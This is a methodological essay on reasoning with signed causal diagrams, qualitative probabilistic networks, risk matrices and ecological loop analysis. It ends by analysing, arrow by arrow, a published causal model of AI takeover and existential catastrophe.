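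Labels of this kind still allow comparisons between arrows into the same variable. To combine labels along paths, the modeller has to know how the scales relate to each other, though not always their exact values. In the table, both paths end at catastrophe, so the strong path would outweigh the other if the cut-off for misuse were at least as high as the one for concentration. But someone has to establish that it is, and readers can't check this from a diagram that shows only the words.

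### Orders of magnitude and intervals

Another approach is to compare effects with each other. *Refining Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* uses four relations, in which one effect can be negligible compared with another, distant from it, comparable to it or close to it. In its example, illness makes a hospital stay more likely and fitness makes one less likely. If the effect of fitness is negligible compared with that of illness, and both variables change by similar amounts, the hospital stay becomes more likely. This reasoning needs no cut-off, but it does need judgments about pairs of arrows, and a diagram with forty arrows has 780 pairs.

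The same paper also uses the labels "big", "medium" and "little" for ranges of probability change, without specifying the boundaries between them. It uses one boundary for the strength of an arrow and another for the size of a change in a variable. Its table has eight ways to combine a positive change with a positive arrow, and the labels alone give a definite result for only three. An assumption about where the boundaries lie gives the other five a definite result.

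A related system, the kappa calculus, ranks probabilities by powers of a very small number *ε* and treats anything of order *ε*² as negligible next to anything of order *ε*. Renooij and van der Gaag point out that the results are guaranteed only if *ε* is infinitesimal. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover rare catastrophes, whose probabilities are small but not infinitesimal. With real probabilities, small effects accumulate. If *ε* is 0.1, ten separate effects of size *ε*² add up to 0.1, which is as large as a single effect of size *ε*.

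*Complexity Results for Enhanced Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (Kwisthout and Tel, 2008) studies networks in which each arrow carries an interval for the change in probability. A plain plus is the interval from 0 to 1, and a strong plus runs from *α* to 1. The paper's example is a choice about radiotherapy, which tends to shrink a tumour but can leave scar tissue. Suppose doctors estimate that therapy makes tumour reduction 40 to 60 percentage points more likely, and that reduction makes the patient 40 to 70 points more likely to survive six weeks. They also estimate that therapy makes scarring 0 to 20 points more likely, and that scarring lowers the chance of survival by 0 to 10 points. The benefit is between 16 and 42 points and the harm is at most 2, so therapy raises the chance of survival by at least 14 points. These ranges are invented, but they contain the probabilities in the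 original example, where the gain is about 29 points. An expert can give intervals this wide with little more effort than labels, and the intervals can differ from arrow to arrow without causing confusion about scales.

### What the extra detail costs in computing time

*Refining Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* reports that computing time for plain signs grows with the square of the network's size. This guarantee does not hold for strength labels, because a variable's index may change again with every path that reaches it, and the number of paths can grow exponentially.

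Kwisthout and Tel prove that inference with intervals is NP-hard. Their proof exploits the fact that no effect can exceed 1, so the method trims every sum to the range from −1 to 1. Because of the trimming, the result of adding the intervals [½, 1], [−½, ½] and [−1, −½] depends on the order:

| Added first | Sum after trimming | Result with the remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| [½, 1] and [−½, ½] | [0, 1] | [−1, ½] |
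| [−½, ½] and [−1, −½] | [−1, 0] | [−½, 1] |
| [½, 1] and [−1, −½] | [−½, ½] | [−1, 1] |

The interval [−1, 1] gives no information. The other two results can stand for "false" and "true". Kwisthout and Tel link many such fragments into a network that yields an informative answer, for some order of addition, exactly when a given logical formula has a solution. Deciding whether such formulas have solutions is a standard NP-complete problem. The proof still works if every interval begins and ends at a multiple of one quarter. They suspect that inference is also hard for labels that only distinguish strong from weak, but they leave the question open.

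Kwisthout and Tel acknowledge that part of the difficulty comes from the method's sensitivity to order. The result concerns the worst case, as does the hardness of resolving trade-offs. For a hand-drawn diagram of AI risk, it matters less than whether experts can supply intervals narrow enough to be useful and wide enough to contain the true values.

### The dispute over risk matrices

Risk managers have long combined ordered labels in a simpler way. They rate how often a hazard occurs and how severe it is, then look up the pair in a coloured table called a risk matrix. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed these tables mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 percent. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate the smaller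 of two risks higher.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example of such a reversal. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably count as frequent. The small leak is negligible in severity and is rated medium, while the large one is rated high. Yet the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

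The errors can be systematic. Cox considers hazards whose frequency falls as their severity rises, which is common because people work hardest to prevent the worst events. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 with a boundary at 0.5, and frequency equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with frequency 0.4 and severity 0.35 is low on both scales and is rated low, although its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.14. A hazard with frequency 0.6 and severity 0.15 is rated medium, although its risk is only 0.09. In this example, every medium-rated hazard is a smaller risk than every low-rated one, so choosing at random would work better than following the matrix.

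Many organisations also turn the categories into numbers and multiply them. Krisper objects that an ordered scale defines which category is higher but not by how much, so multiplying its values is meaningless. For example, ratings of 3 and 1 multiply to 3, and ratings of 2 and 2 multiply to 4. If the organisation had called its top category 5 instead of 3, the first product would be 5 and the ranking would reverse, even though the hazards were the same. Enhanced networks avoid this mistake because they multiply bounds on probabilities. However, they often return "?", while a risk matrix always produces a colour.

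Critics disagree about the remedy. Krisper wants to replace matrices with numerical ranges and probability distributions. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's concern on twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, which is strongly negative, as Cox's argument requires. The "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix did not place any of the twelve infections in a higher category than one that posed a larger risk. They produced such a reversal only by adding data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. They conclude that matrices can inform decisions but shouldn't determine them. The test is small, and its severity scores, which run from 10 to 100,000, are judgments.

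In *Improving risk matrices*, Levine (2012) proposes logarithmic scales, which better separate risks of very different sizes. They also allow limited arithmetic. If each category covers a factor of ten, adding the category numbers of two arrows places the product of their strengths in a range spanning a factor of 100. A two-arrow path is then certain to outweigh another two-arrow path if its sum is at least two higher. The uncertainty grows with path length, reaching a factor of 1,000 with three arrows.

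*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) rebuilds the risk matrix used in weather forecasting around numerical thresholds. Taggart and Wilke show that mutually exclusive severity categories can trigger a warning for the less dangerous of two forecasts but not for the other. Suppose a warning requires at least a 10 percent chance of any one category. A forecast with a 9 percent chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain triggers no warning, while an 11 percent chance of moderate rain alone does. They instead use the categories "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". The more dangerous forecast then has a 27 percent chance of at least moderate rain and triggers a warning. The definition of stochastic dominance also uses the probability of reaching or exceeding each level.

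Clearer presentation also helps readers. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants. People understood a matrix better when its axes were numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5, because the underlying scale grew fivefold at each step. But the matrix was not always better than plain text. The Winton Centre's leaflet on this research, *The Risk Matrix*, reports that people using a redesigned matrix, whose cells grow with the risk, answered only 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly.

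Logarithmic categories, weather thresholds and geometric axis labels all improve the matrix by tying its categories to numbers. Causal diagrams can be improved in the same way. If a modeller states next to the diagram that "strong" means at least 30 points, readers can check which conclusions follow, even if the figure for each arrow remains a rough judgment.

### When labels are enough

If one cut-off applies to the whole graph, labels can settle the following cases without anyone stating its value:

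- **A strong path against a sufficiently weak one.** A path of strong arrows outweighs a single opposing path that has at least as many weak arrows as the strong path has arrows.
- **Two direct effects on the same outcome.** If one intervention has a strong arrow to the outcome and another has a weak one, and neither has any other path to it, the strong one changes the outcome at least as much.
- **Effects in the same direction.** Adding a weak benefit to a strong direct benefit leaves a benefit that is still strong.

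Other questions require numbers, though bounds may be enough:

- **Parallel weak paths.** Whether many weak drawbacks outweigh a strong benefit depends on their sum. The international standard on risk assessment, as Vatanpour and colleagues quote it, likewise warns that no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium risk.
- **Long chains.** With a cut-off of 30 points, five strong arrows in a row guarantee an effect of only 0.24 points, but the effect could be close to 100. Calling the whole chain "strong" would be meaningless.
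- **Ranking most interventions.** Two interventions with the same label may differ greatly in effect. If they work through paths of different lengths, even the one with the stronger labels may have the smaller effect.
- **Weighing cost.** Suppose one policy has a strong effect and costs $20 million, while another has a weak effect and costs $1 million. With a cut-off of 30 points, the expensive policy achieves between 1.5 and 5 points per million dollars and the cheap one between 0 and 30, so either could be the better use of money. Cox draws the same conclusion for risk matrices, whose categories can't show how to divide a budget among countermeasures.

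## Feedback loops: simulations and field tests from ecology

If one AI company speeds up because its rivals do, and the rivals speed up because it does, the arrows in the causal model form a loop. A qualitative probabilistic network can't represent that loop. Its tables give each variable's probabilities for fixed values of its parents, and in a loop every variable is among its own causes, so there is no variable from which to start the calculation. Ecologists have to model loops because predators and prey affect each other. They have also compared their predictions with what happened in real lakes and on islands.

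### Unrolling a loop over time

A modeller can remove a loop by giving each variable a separate copy for each time period. One company's pace this year then affects its rival's pace next year, which affects the first company's pace the year after. No arrow points back in time, so the graph is acyclic and the usual sign rules apply.

Giving each variable a separate copy for every period creates many paths. If two variables each affect both themselves and each other one period later, the number of directed paths from a variable to its own later copy doubles with each additional period and reaches 512 after ten. In the race between companies, every arrow is positive, so every path is too. Speeding up one company therefore never slows either of them later, however many periods the graph covers.

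A single minus arrow changes this. If government rules take the rival's place, they tighten when development speeds up and then slow it down. After two periods, one path from pace back to pace is positive and one is negative, so the net effect is already "?". After ten periods, there are 256 of each.

### Levins's loop analysis

Richard Levins used loop analysis to answer a narrower question without removing the feedback loop. If a system is at equilibrium and one variable then comes under a lasting push, in which direction does each variable's equilibrium level move? Ecologists call such a push a press. Bioregional Assessments, an Australian programme on the effects of coal mining and coal seam gas, contrasts it with a pulse, a sudden change that moves the system away from equilibrium only temporarily.

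The effects form a square matrix *A*. Its entry *a*ᵢⱼ is the effect of variable *j* on the rate at which variable *i* changes, measured near the equilibrium. The diagonal entries are the variables' effects on themselves, which are usually negative because a crowded population grows more slowly. If *p* lists the pushes and *x* the resulting changes in level, the system settles where *Ax* + *p* = 0, so *x* = −*A*⁻¹*p*. Levins worked out what the signs of the entries in *A* imply about the signs of *x*.

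Feedback can reverse the direct effect of a push even with two variables. Take the following invented effects:

| Effect of | On the pace of development | On the strictness of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of development | +0.5 | +1 |
| Strictness of rules | −1 | −1 |

Faster development attracts money and talent, which speed it up further. It also leads governments to tighten the rules. Strict rules slow development, but they gradually erode through exemptions. Suppose a campaign adds a constant push of 1 towards stricter rules. With pace and strictness measured as changes from their starting levels, pace stops changing when 0.5 × pace − strictness = 0, and strictness stops changing when pace − strictness + 1 = 0. Solving these equations gives a fall of 2 in pace and 1 in strictness. The rules end up looser than before, even though the campaign pushed to tighten them, because development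 slows so much that governments have less reason to keep them strict.

If one unit of time is a year, the rules are stricter than before for nearly two and a half years and then become looser. Measurements taken after two years would therefore show the opposite of the long-run effect. The reversal depends on the self-effect of pace. If that entry were −0.5 instead of +0.5, strictness would settle a third of a unit higher.

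The campaign is a press, so it leaves all four effects in place. The interventions in earlier sections instead set a variable and delete the arrows into it. If a law fixed strictness at a higher level, it would cut the loop, and pace in this example would keep falling because nothing would steady it.

### The stability assumption

The formula assumes that the system returns to its equilibrium after a small disturbance. In the race, suppose each company's pace has a self-effect of −1 and responds to the other's with strength 0.5. A push of 1 raises the first company's pace by 1 directly, by another 0.25 after one trip around the loop, by another 0.0625 after two, and so on. These increases add up to about 1.33. Iles and Novak (2016), in *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs*, use the same kind of sum over increasingly long paths to break down the net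 effects in a food web.

If each company responds with strength 1.1 instead, every trip around the loop adds more than the one before, and pace rises without limit. The formula −*A*⁻¹*p* still gives a fall of 4.8, which has the wrong sign. Both versions of the race have the same signs, so a signed diagram can't show whether pace levels off.

Justus explains how Levins restated a standard stability test in terms of loops. To pass, a system must have negative feedback at every level, from single variables up to the whole system, and the feedback must be stronger at the lower levels than at the higher ones. Signs alone are usually not enough to determine whether a system passes, which Justus considers a serious limitation. Loop analysis therefore assumes stability for most systems, and an ecologist can defend that assumption by pointing to populations that have persisted for a long time.

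### How often signs fix the response

Larger systems contain many loops, and their contributions often conflict. Dambacher, Li and Rossignol (2003), in *Qualitative predictions in model ecosystems*, give the example of a plankton community with five variables. Variable 4 supports variable 2 both directly and by supporting variable 3, which supports 5, which supports 2. But variable 4 also suppresses 5. A lasting push on variable 4 therefore makes two positive contributions to variable 2 and one negative one, and variable 2 rises unless the effect of suppressing 5 outweighs the other two.

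Dambacher and colleagues turn this count into a prediction weight, the net number of contributions divided by the total number. Here the weight is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A weight of 1 means that all contributions have the same sign, and 0 means that half are positive and half are negative. Of the 25 responses in the plankton model, eight have a weight of 1 and five have a weight of 0.

They then tested how well the weight predicts the correct sign. They took 18 signed models with five or ten variables and gave each one 5,000 sets of random strengths between 0.01 and 1. After discarding the unstable systems, they compared the majority sign of the contributions with the sign of the numerical response. When the weight was above 0.5, meaning that more than three-quarters of the contributions agreed, the majority sign was generally right more than 90 percent of the time. Below 0.5, accuracy dropped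 quickly. The test compared loop counts only with numerical versions of the same graphs, so it doesn't show whether the graphs describe real ecosystems.

In realistic food webs, most responses may fall below the threshold. Dambacher and colleagues calculated weights for a published model of Narragansett Bay and found an average of 0.10, with none above 0.31. Novak, Wootton and colleagues concluded in *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge* (2011) that predictions become too ambiguous to be useful at about 25 pairwise interactions, unless the interaction strengths are known accurately.

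The appendix, Novak's *Calculating the weighted-predictions matrix of loop analysis* (2011), covers 17 food webs that ecologists had mapped in the field. The strengths were hypothetical, but the links were real. Signs alone predicted between 50 and 60 percent of the responses correctly, where a coin flip would get 50. Ten of the 17 webs scored exactly 50 percent after rounding. Some examples:

| Food web | Groups of species | Links | Responses predicted correctly |
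|---|---|---|---|
| Canton Creek | 102 | 696 | 60% |
| Chesapeake Bay | 31 | 67 | 56% |
| Bridge Brook Lake | 25 | 104 | 51% |
| Grassland | 61 | 97 | 50% |
| El Verde rainforest | 155 | 1,507 | 50% |

Size alone does not explain these scores, since the Canton Creek web is far larger than the grassland web. Even rough estimates of interaction strength did better on average than signs alone. Measuring the strongest interactions well slowed the loss of accuracy, while measuring only the weakest ones well made little difference.

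These results probably overstate the problem for a typical risk diagram. In a food web, almost every link forms a feedback loop, because more prey support more predators, which then reduce the prey. A risk diagram with 25 arrows and only one or two loops has far fewer conflicting contributions. But adding the missing reactions of governments, rivals and the public would make it more like a food web.

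### Sampling strengths and counting signs

Ecologists now often use sampling instead of counting loops. They keep the signs, draw a random strength for every arrow, discard unstable systems, calculate the response and repeat this thousands of times. If a species increases in 75 percent of the draws, they may report 75 percent support for an increase. In *Predicting the ecosystem-wide impacts of eradication with limited information*, Buckley, Han and colleagues (2022) recommend a probabilistic approach of this kind for eradications, because too little is known about species interactions to build a numerical model.

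That 75 percent is a share of the draws. It is the probability of an increase only if the strengths in the real system follow the same distribution as the sampled ones. Suppose *X* raises *Y* directly with strength *d* and also raises *Z* with strength *a*, which lowers *Y* with strength *b*. If every self-effect is −1, a push of 1 on *X* changes *Y* by *d* − *ab*. *Y* increases in 75 percent of cases when all three strengths are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, but in only 55 percent when they are drawn evenly between 0 and 2. Neither range reflects any knowledge about *X*, *Y* or *Z*, yet a reader would take the first result as fairly good news and the second as close to even odds.

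The choice of interaction strengths can reverse a general conclusion. In studies with arbitrary strengths, more densely connected food webs were harder to predict. Iles and Novak instead derived the strengths from body size, which governs how fast animals grow, eat and use energy. They simulated 5,000 networks and then introduced errors of up to a factor of ten. More densely connected webs were easier to predict, because they contained many weak interactions and a few very strong ones. Larger webs were still harder to predict.

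Ecologists can use body size to justify their choice of distribution for interaction strengths. Anyone who samples strengths for a diagram of AI catastrophe needs a comparable justification, or else should report results for several very different distributions. If an effect has the same sign in every draw under all of them, that is good evidence that the structure of the graph determines the sign. If the sign appears in only 70 or 80 percent of draws, the result is weak evidence unless the modeller can justify the distribution.

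### Predictions about real interventions

For eight years, ecologists trapped invasive rusty crayfish in Wisconsin's 64-hectare Sparkling Lake. According to *Food web consequences of long-term invasive crayfish control* (Hansen, Hein and colleagues, 2013), the crayfish declined by 99 percent, while native crayfish and sunfish became about a hundred times more abundant. The researchers had expected the invertebrates on the lake bed to increase too, since crayfish eat them, but fish began to eat more of them as the crayfish disappeared. Snails became more common, while amphipods and mayflies became rarer. Removing the crayfish directly helped all three groups, but for amphipods and mayflies the indirect effect of increased predation by fish was larger.

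In *Whole-lake invasive crayfish removal and qualitative modeling reveal habitat-specific food web topology*, Hansen, Tunney and colleagues (2017) later checked which signed webs could have produced these results. They tried every combination of 32 plausible links, about 4.3 billion webs. Only 308,833 of these, or 0.0072 percent, matched the observed responses on the stony parts of the lake bed, and 12,673 matched those on sand. Different links mattered in the two habitats even though the species were the same.

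The tiny shares of matching webs show how much the predictions depend on which links the modeller includes. Every link in the list was biologically plausible and had a sign fixed in advance, yet most combinations gave at least one wrong answer. The shares do not mean that signed models are almost always wrong about any one species, because the fit was made after the event and a web had to get the whole pattern right to count as a match.

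A forecast for Macquarie Island, between Australia and Antarctica, was made before the outcome was known. An earlier intervention there had gone badly. *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* describes how eradicating feral cats, which preyed on rabbits, led to the rabbits rapidly damaging vegetation across the island. Two minus arrows, from cats to rabbits and from rabbits to plants, are enough to predict that removing cats would harm the plants. But other factors also limited the rabbits, whose numbers later seemed to decline again without cats or further releases of the myxoma virus.

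Managers then set out to remove rabbits, rats and mice together. Raymond, McInnes and colleagues (2011) modelled the consequences while the project was under way, in *Qualitative modelling of invasive species eradication on subantarctic Macquarie Island*. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Subantarctic islands in the spotlight* reports that the modelling supported the benefits the planners expected. The modelling also indicated that, without the three pests, non-native redpolls and starlings might multiply and affect invertebrates and plants. This warning is quoted in *Modelling the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project*, a summary from ACAP, an international agreement on albatrosses and petrels.

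Six months after the baiting, vegetation was recovering and burrowing seabirds were more active. *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic* (Springer, 2016) reports that the eradication was declared successful in 2014. The early recovery agrees with the forecast, but it is an easy test because rabbits eat plants and rats prey on seabirds, so people would have predicted the recovery without a model. The warning about redpolls and starlings is a better test of loop analysis because it depends on indirect effects.

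### Learning the signs from data

All these models took their signs from what ecologists already believed. Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions*, examined whether good data could supply the signs instead. They used 110 laboratory ecosystems, each with three to five single-celled species counted daily for 19 days. For each ecosystem, they found 500 sets of growth rates and interaction strengths that fitted the counts about equally well.

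The 500 models rarely agreed on anything else. In 91 percent of cases where the researchers simulated a lasting push on one species, fewer than 85 percent of the models agreed on the direction of the response. They agreed on whether two species were competitors, partners, or predator and prey for fewer than 1 percent of the interactions. Nobody carried out the pushes in the laboratory, so the study measures disagreement between models. But whenever the models disagreed, at least some must have been wrong, and the data gave no reason to prefer one to another.

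The direct way to measure the matrix is to press each variable in turn and record how all the others respond. Dambacher and colleagues found only two published examples of this in natural systems, an old field and a university lawn.

*Sign Identifiability of Causal Effects in Stationary Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows what can be learned from a single snapshot of many cases, without perturbing the system. It assumes that the graph is known, that effects are linear, and that the system is stable and fluctuates around a fixed level. A system in which everything happened twice as fast would produce the same snapshot, so the absolute strengths of the effects can't be recovered, but their signs sometimes can. Depending on the arrow, the correlations always determine its sign, never determine it, or determine it only when they take certain values.

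If *X* affects *Y* and nothing else connects them, the arrow has the same sign as their correlation. If they also share a common cause, the data sometimes determine the arrow's sign and sometimes fit either one. For a loop between *X* and *Y* with independent disturbances, the underlying equation implies only that a positive correlation requires at least one positive arrow. If two companies' spending on AI rises and falls together, each may be copying the other, or one may be copying a rival that ignores it or even cuts spending in response. These results also concern only single arrows, and someone who knew every sign in the loop would still have to work out the net effect.

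### AI development without an equilibrium

In Sparkling Lake, the crayfish did not recover significantly in the four years after trapping ended, so researchers could compare one fairly steady state with another. AI capabilities, investment and use have been rising for years and have no resting level to return to, so the formula for a press has no steady state to predict. As the race example showed, the formula can even give the wrong sign for a runaway system.

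Dinno, in *Loop Analyst*, a software package for the method, states that all variables should turn over at similar speeds, within about a factor of ten. This assumption fails too, because AI companies replace their models within months, while a law may take years to pass and a treaty decades. A modeller can treat the slow variables as fixed and study the fast ones, but the answer may reverse once the slow ones respond, as with the campaign for stricter rules.

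*The web of conflict-related interactions in Colombia* applies loop analysis to a mix of ecological and social factors in an armed conflict, so social variables are not in themselves the problem. The analysis depends on the same conditions there, and someone has to argue that they hold.

For AI risk, a graph unrolled over time is the safer tool because it doesn't assume the system reaches equilibrium. The modeller chooses a date and finds the policy's effect on each variable up to then. Tracking these effects over time also matters because a catastrophe can't be undone. A policy that lowers the eventual yearly risk but raises it for the next three years might do more harm than good, and comparing equilibrium levels would miss those three years. Signs alone determine the direction of the effect if every path up to the chosen date has the same sign, as in a race where everyone responds only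 by speeding up. Once a regulator or a worried public acts to slow the race, paths with opposite signs appear within a few periods, and the direction depends on how strong the reaction is and how soon it comes.

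## A published AI risk model worked through arrow by arrow

The AI Transition Model, from the Longterm Wiki, a website about priorities in AI safety, is a diagram of how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe or shape the far future. As published in early 2026, it has seven root factors, three scenarios, two outcomes and 25 arrows. The arrows run from factors to scenarios and from scenarios to outcomes, so there are no feedback loops and the sign rules apply directly. Each arrow has a strength label and a direction ("increases", "decreases" or "mixed"), and five are mixed.

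### Who made it and what it is for

Ozzie Gooen built Longterm Wiki at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that makes software for numerical estimation. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the pages and guessed many of the percentages and grades on them. According to *About This Wiki*, the site has about 550 pages, some 80 of which describe analytical models with causal diagrams. It is meant to help funders, researchers and policymakers who ask, "Where should the next marginal dollar or researcher-hour go?" Signs are poorly suited to answering that question because it is about ranking and size.

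The model has changed over time. The wiki's data file and its web page on AI takeover differ on two arrows. The data file has an arrow from misuse to takeover that a February 2026 copy of the page lacks, and the page marks the arrow from AI uses to takeover as mixed, but the data file does not. Further revision looks unlikely for now because Gooen left for Google DeepMind later in 2026, and *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* announced that the institute would keep its main software running but do no new research.

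Gooen and QURI do not claim that the marks mean what they would in a qualitative probabilistic network. "Increases" may just be shorthand for "tends to make worse". Reading the arrows as strict signs therefore tests what the diagram would support if someone used it to argue for a policy, not whether Gooen and QURI reasoned correctly.

### The arrows around takeover

The three scenarios are AI takeover, human-caused catastrophe and long-term lock-in, in which a set of values or a distribution of power becomes permanent. The outcomes are existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity or of its long-term prospects, and long-term trajectory, which the data file describes as the quality of the future.

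The part of the model around takeover shows how the marks work. The Longterm Wiki's *AI Takeover* page of February 2026 has six arrows into the scenario and two out of it. The last sign in this table comes from the data file:

| From | To | Sign | The wiki's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment potential | AI takeover | + | risk of AI systems pursuing misaligned goals |
| AI capabilities | AI takeover | + | overall capability level of frontier systems |
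| Transition turbulence | AI takeover | + | disruption during the transition |
| Civilizational competence | AI takeover | − | society's ability to manage the transition wisely |
| AI uses | AI takeover | ? | how AI systems are deployed and applied |
| AI ownership | AI takeover | ? | who controls and benefits from AI systems |
| AI takeover | Existential catastrophe | + | a catastrophe if AI values are misaligned with humanity's |
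| AI takeover | Long-term trajectory | + | shapes the character of the world afterwards |

Some of these signs are hard to dispute because of how the wiki defines the factor. A society that manages the transition "wisely" is more or less by definition one where takeover is less likely, and the name "risk of misaligned goals" already describes a danger. The minus on competence is therefore easy to defend but not very informative, because a policymaker would still need to know which laws or institutions make a society competent in this sense.

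The plus on capabilities is more substantive and easier to dispute. A strict plus has to hold whatever values the other factors take. If society is highly competent and nearly all AI systems are well aligned, more capable systems might be better at catching the few that are not, making takeover less likely. If that can happen, the arrow should be mixed. A modeller could instead keep the plus and put the defensive benefit on an arrow from capabilities to competence, and that arrow matters a good deal.

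Turbulence has a similar problem. It can leave governments too distracted to control AI, but a small disaster can also serve as a warning and lead to precautions. Which effect is larger presumably depends on whether the disaster damages the institutions that would have to respond.

According to the description of the arrow from takeover to catastrophe, takeover leads to catastrophe *if* the AI's values are misaligned with humanity's. The arrow is still positive, because a positive arrow can have zero effect when the values are aligned. But the condition means that misalignment affects both whether takeover happens and how bad it is, so misalignment should also have its own arrow to catastrophe. That arrow would be positive and wouldn't change any of the signs below.

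### The fourteen net effects

Seven factors and two outcomes make fourteen questions of the form "if this factor rises, does that outcome become more or less likely?" (or better or worse, for the trajectory). Multiplying signs along each path and adding them across paths gives these answers:

| If this factor rises | Existential catastrophe | Long-term trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment potential | + | ? |
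| AI capabilities | + | ? |
| Transition turbulence | + | ? |
| Misuse potential | + | ? |
| Civilizational competence | − | ? |
| AI uses | ? | ? |
| AI ownership | ? | ? |

Misalignment makes takeover more likely, and takeover makes catastrophe more likely, so that path is positive. The other paths from misalignment to catastrophe are also positive. Every path from competence to catastrophe is negative, because each has exactly one negative arrow. The sign of AI ownership's effect can't be determined, because the first arrow from it is mixed.

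The disagreement between the data file and the web page does not affect the first column. The entry for AI uses is "?" in both versions. On the web page, misuse loses its route through takeover but keeps its positive route through human-caused catastrophe.

The model gives a definite sign for five of the seven factors, a respectable result given that it contains no probabilities. A policy therefore gets a definite minus on catastrophe if all it does is reduce misalignment, capabilities, turbulence or misuse, or raise competence, alone or in combination. For example, alignment research gets a minus if its only effect is to make systems better aligned. If it also makes them more capable, one path lowers the risk and another raises it, so the model returns "?".

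The net effect of restricting the release of model weights is "?" here, as it was in the four-arrow diagram. Restriction reduces misuse, which lowers the chance of catastrophe, but it also changes who owns and controls AI, and ownership has an ambiguous effect. In the smaller diagram, the "?" came from two definite but opposing effects, so estimates of their sizes would have resolved it. Here, someone first has to work out what the ownership factor measures.

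### One arrow and the whole second column

All seven factors have an arrow to lock-in, and the arrow from lock-in to the long-term trajectory is mixed. Each factor therefore has at least one path to the trajectory that ends in "?". One such path is enough to leave the sign of a factor's overall effect on the trajectory undetermined, so this single arrow makes half of the model's conclusions fail.

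The mark is reasonable because lock-in makes an arrangement permanent, so whether it improves the future depends on the arrangement. A permanent dictatorship would be terrible, but permanent protection against one might be very good. If someone insisted on a sign, we could try both positive and negative, but we would first have to deal with the arrow from takeover.

In the data file, takeover "increases" the long-term trajectory, which is the quality of the future. Read literally, this means that takeover improves the future, and that misalignment does too along this path, because it makes takeover more likely. Nobody at QURI can have meant that. The web page says that takeover "shapes the character" of the world afterwards, which gives no direction, and "increases" was probably just the data format's word for a strong influence. The natural correction is to read takeover as making the future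 worse.

With that repair, treating lock-in as harmful gives five of the seven factors a definite sign. Misalignment, capabilities, turbulence and misuse worsen the future, because each makes takeover and lock-in more likely and both now count as harmful. Competence improves the future, while AI uses and AI ownership remain at "?".

Treating lock-in as beneficial gives no factor a sign. Misalignment still worsens the future through takeover, but it now also improves it through lock-in, so the two paths conflict. The other four factors have the same conflict. Changing this one arrow from "mixed" to "decreases" would add five conclusions, while changing it to "increases" would add none. The five conclusions depend on a judgment about whether permanence is good or bad, which has very little to do with AI.

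A better repair is to split the variable into two nodes, one for the lock-in of a harmful arrangement and one for the lock-in of a good one. Both arrows to the trajectory then have clear signs, but the modeller still has to sign the arrows into the new nodes. Competence plausibly makes harmful lock-in less likely and good lock-in more likely, and both effects improve the future. Misalignment, turbulence and misuse plausibly do the reverse. The modeller could therefore sign the overall effect of each of these four factors through lock-in without any numbers and without deciding whether permanence itself is good or bad. The effect of capabilities would still have no clear sign, because more powerful AI makes it easier to entrench any arrangement, good or bad.

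### Factors that have no "up"

Five of the factors can increase or decrease. The other two are AI uses, described as *how* people deploy AI systems, and AI ownership, described as *who* controls and benefits from them. "How" and "who" don't have higher and lower values, which helps explain why these are the two factors with an ambiguous effect on catastrophe.

A transfer of ownership from a company to a government is neither an increase nor a decrease, so a positive or negative sign on this arrow means little. The cancer network has the same problem with type of tumour.

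Giving each factor a direction would help. For example, "AI ownership" could become "the share of the world's AI computing power that the largest company controls". People would still disagree about the sign of its arrow to takeover, because a dominant company has fewer rivals pushing it to cut corners but is also a single point of failure. But they would be disagreeing about the same thing and could look for evidence.

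"AI uses" probably needs to be split into several variables. Letting AI agents run power grids and payment systems with little supervision seems to make takeover easier, while using AI to find and fix software flaws seems to make it harder. A single variable that covers both will always have a mixed effect, however much we learn about each use.

### The missing arrows between factors

The model has no arrows between root factors. Read strictly, it therefore implies, implausibly, that making AI more capable does not affect how people use it, who owns it, or how competent society is. The Longterm Wiki's *AI Risk Parameter Interaction Network Model*, another diagram on the same site, links 22 parameters and identifies seven feedback loops among them.

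Adding a single arrow shows how fragile the five signs are. Suppose more capable AI makes society more competent, for instance by helping officials to analyse policies or researchers to check other AI systems. Capabilities now reach takeover by two routes:

- directly, with a plus
- through competence, with + × − = −

The sum is "?", and so is the effect of capabilities on catastrophe. The likelihood of takeover could now rise or fall, depending on how much capable AI adds to society's competence and how well a competent society can prevent takeover.

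Not every missing arrow does this kind of damage. If capabilities also increase turbulence, which is easy to believe, the new path runs through two pluses and agrees with the old ones. The 42 arrows that one could draw between seven factors fall into three groups:

| New arrow | Number of possible arrows | What happens to the effect on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| From AI uses or AI ownership to any factor | 12 | No change, since both were already "?" |
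| From one of the five signed factors to another | 20 | The starting factor keeps its sign if the arrow has one direction and becomes "?" if it has the other |
| From a signed factor to AI uses or AI ownership | 10 | The starting factor always becomes "?" |

The last row is the most serious. Any factor that affects how people use AI, or who owns it, inherits the ambiguity, whatever the sign of the new arrow. Capabilities affect both, because more capable AI is used for more things and costs more to train, which affects who can afford to own it. Even a modeller who rejects the arrow from capabilities to competence would find it hard to deny these two arrows, and either one changes the plus on capabilities to a "?".

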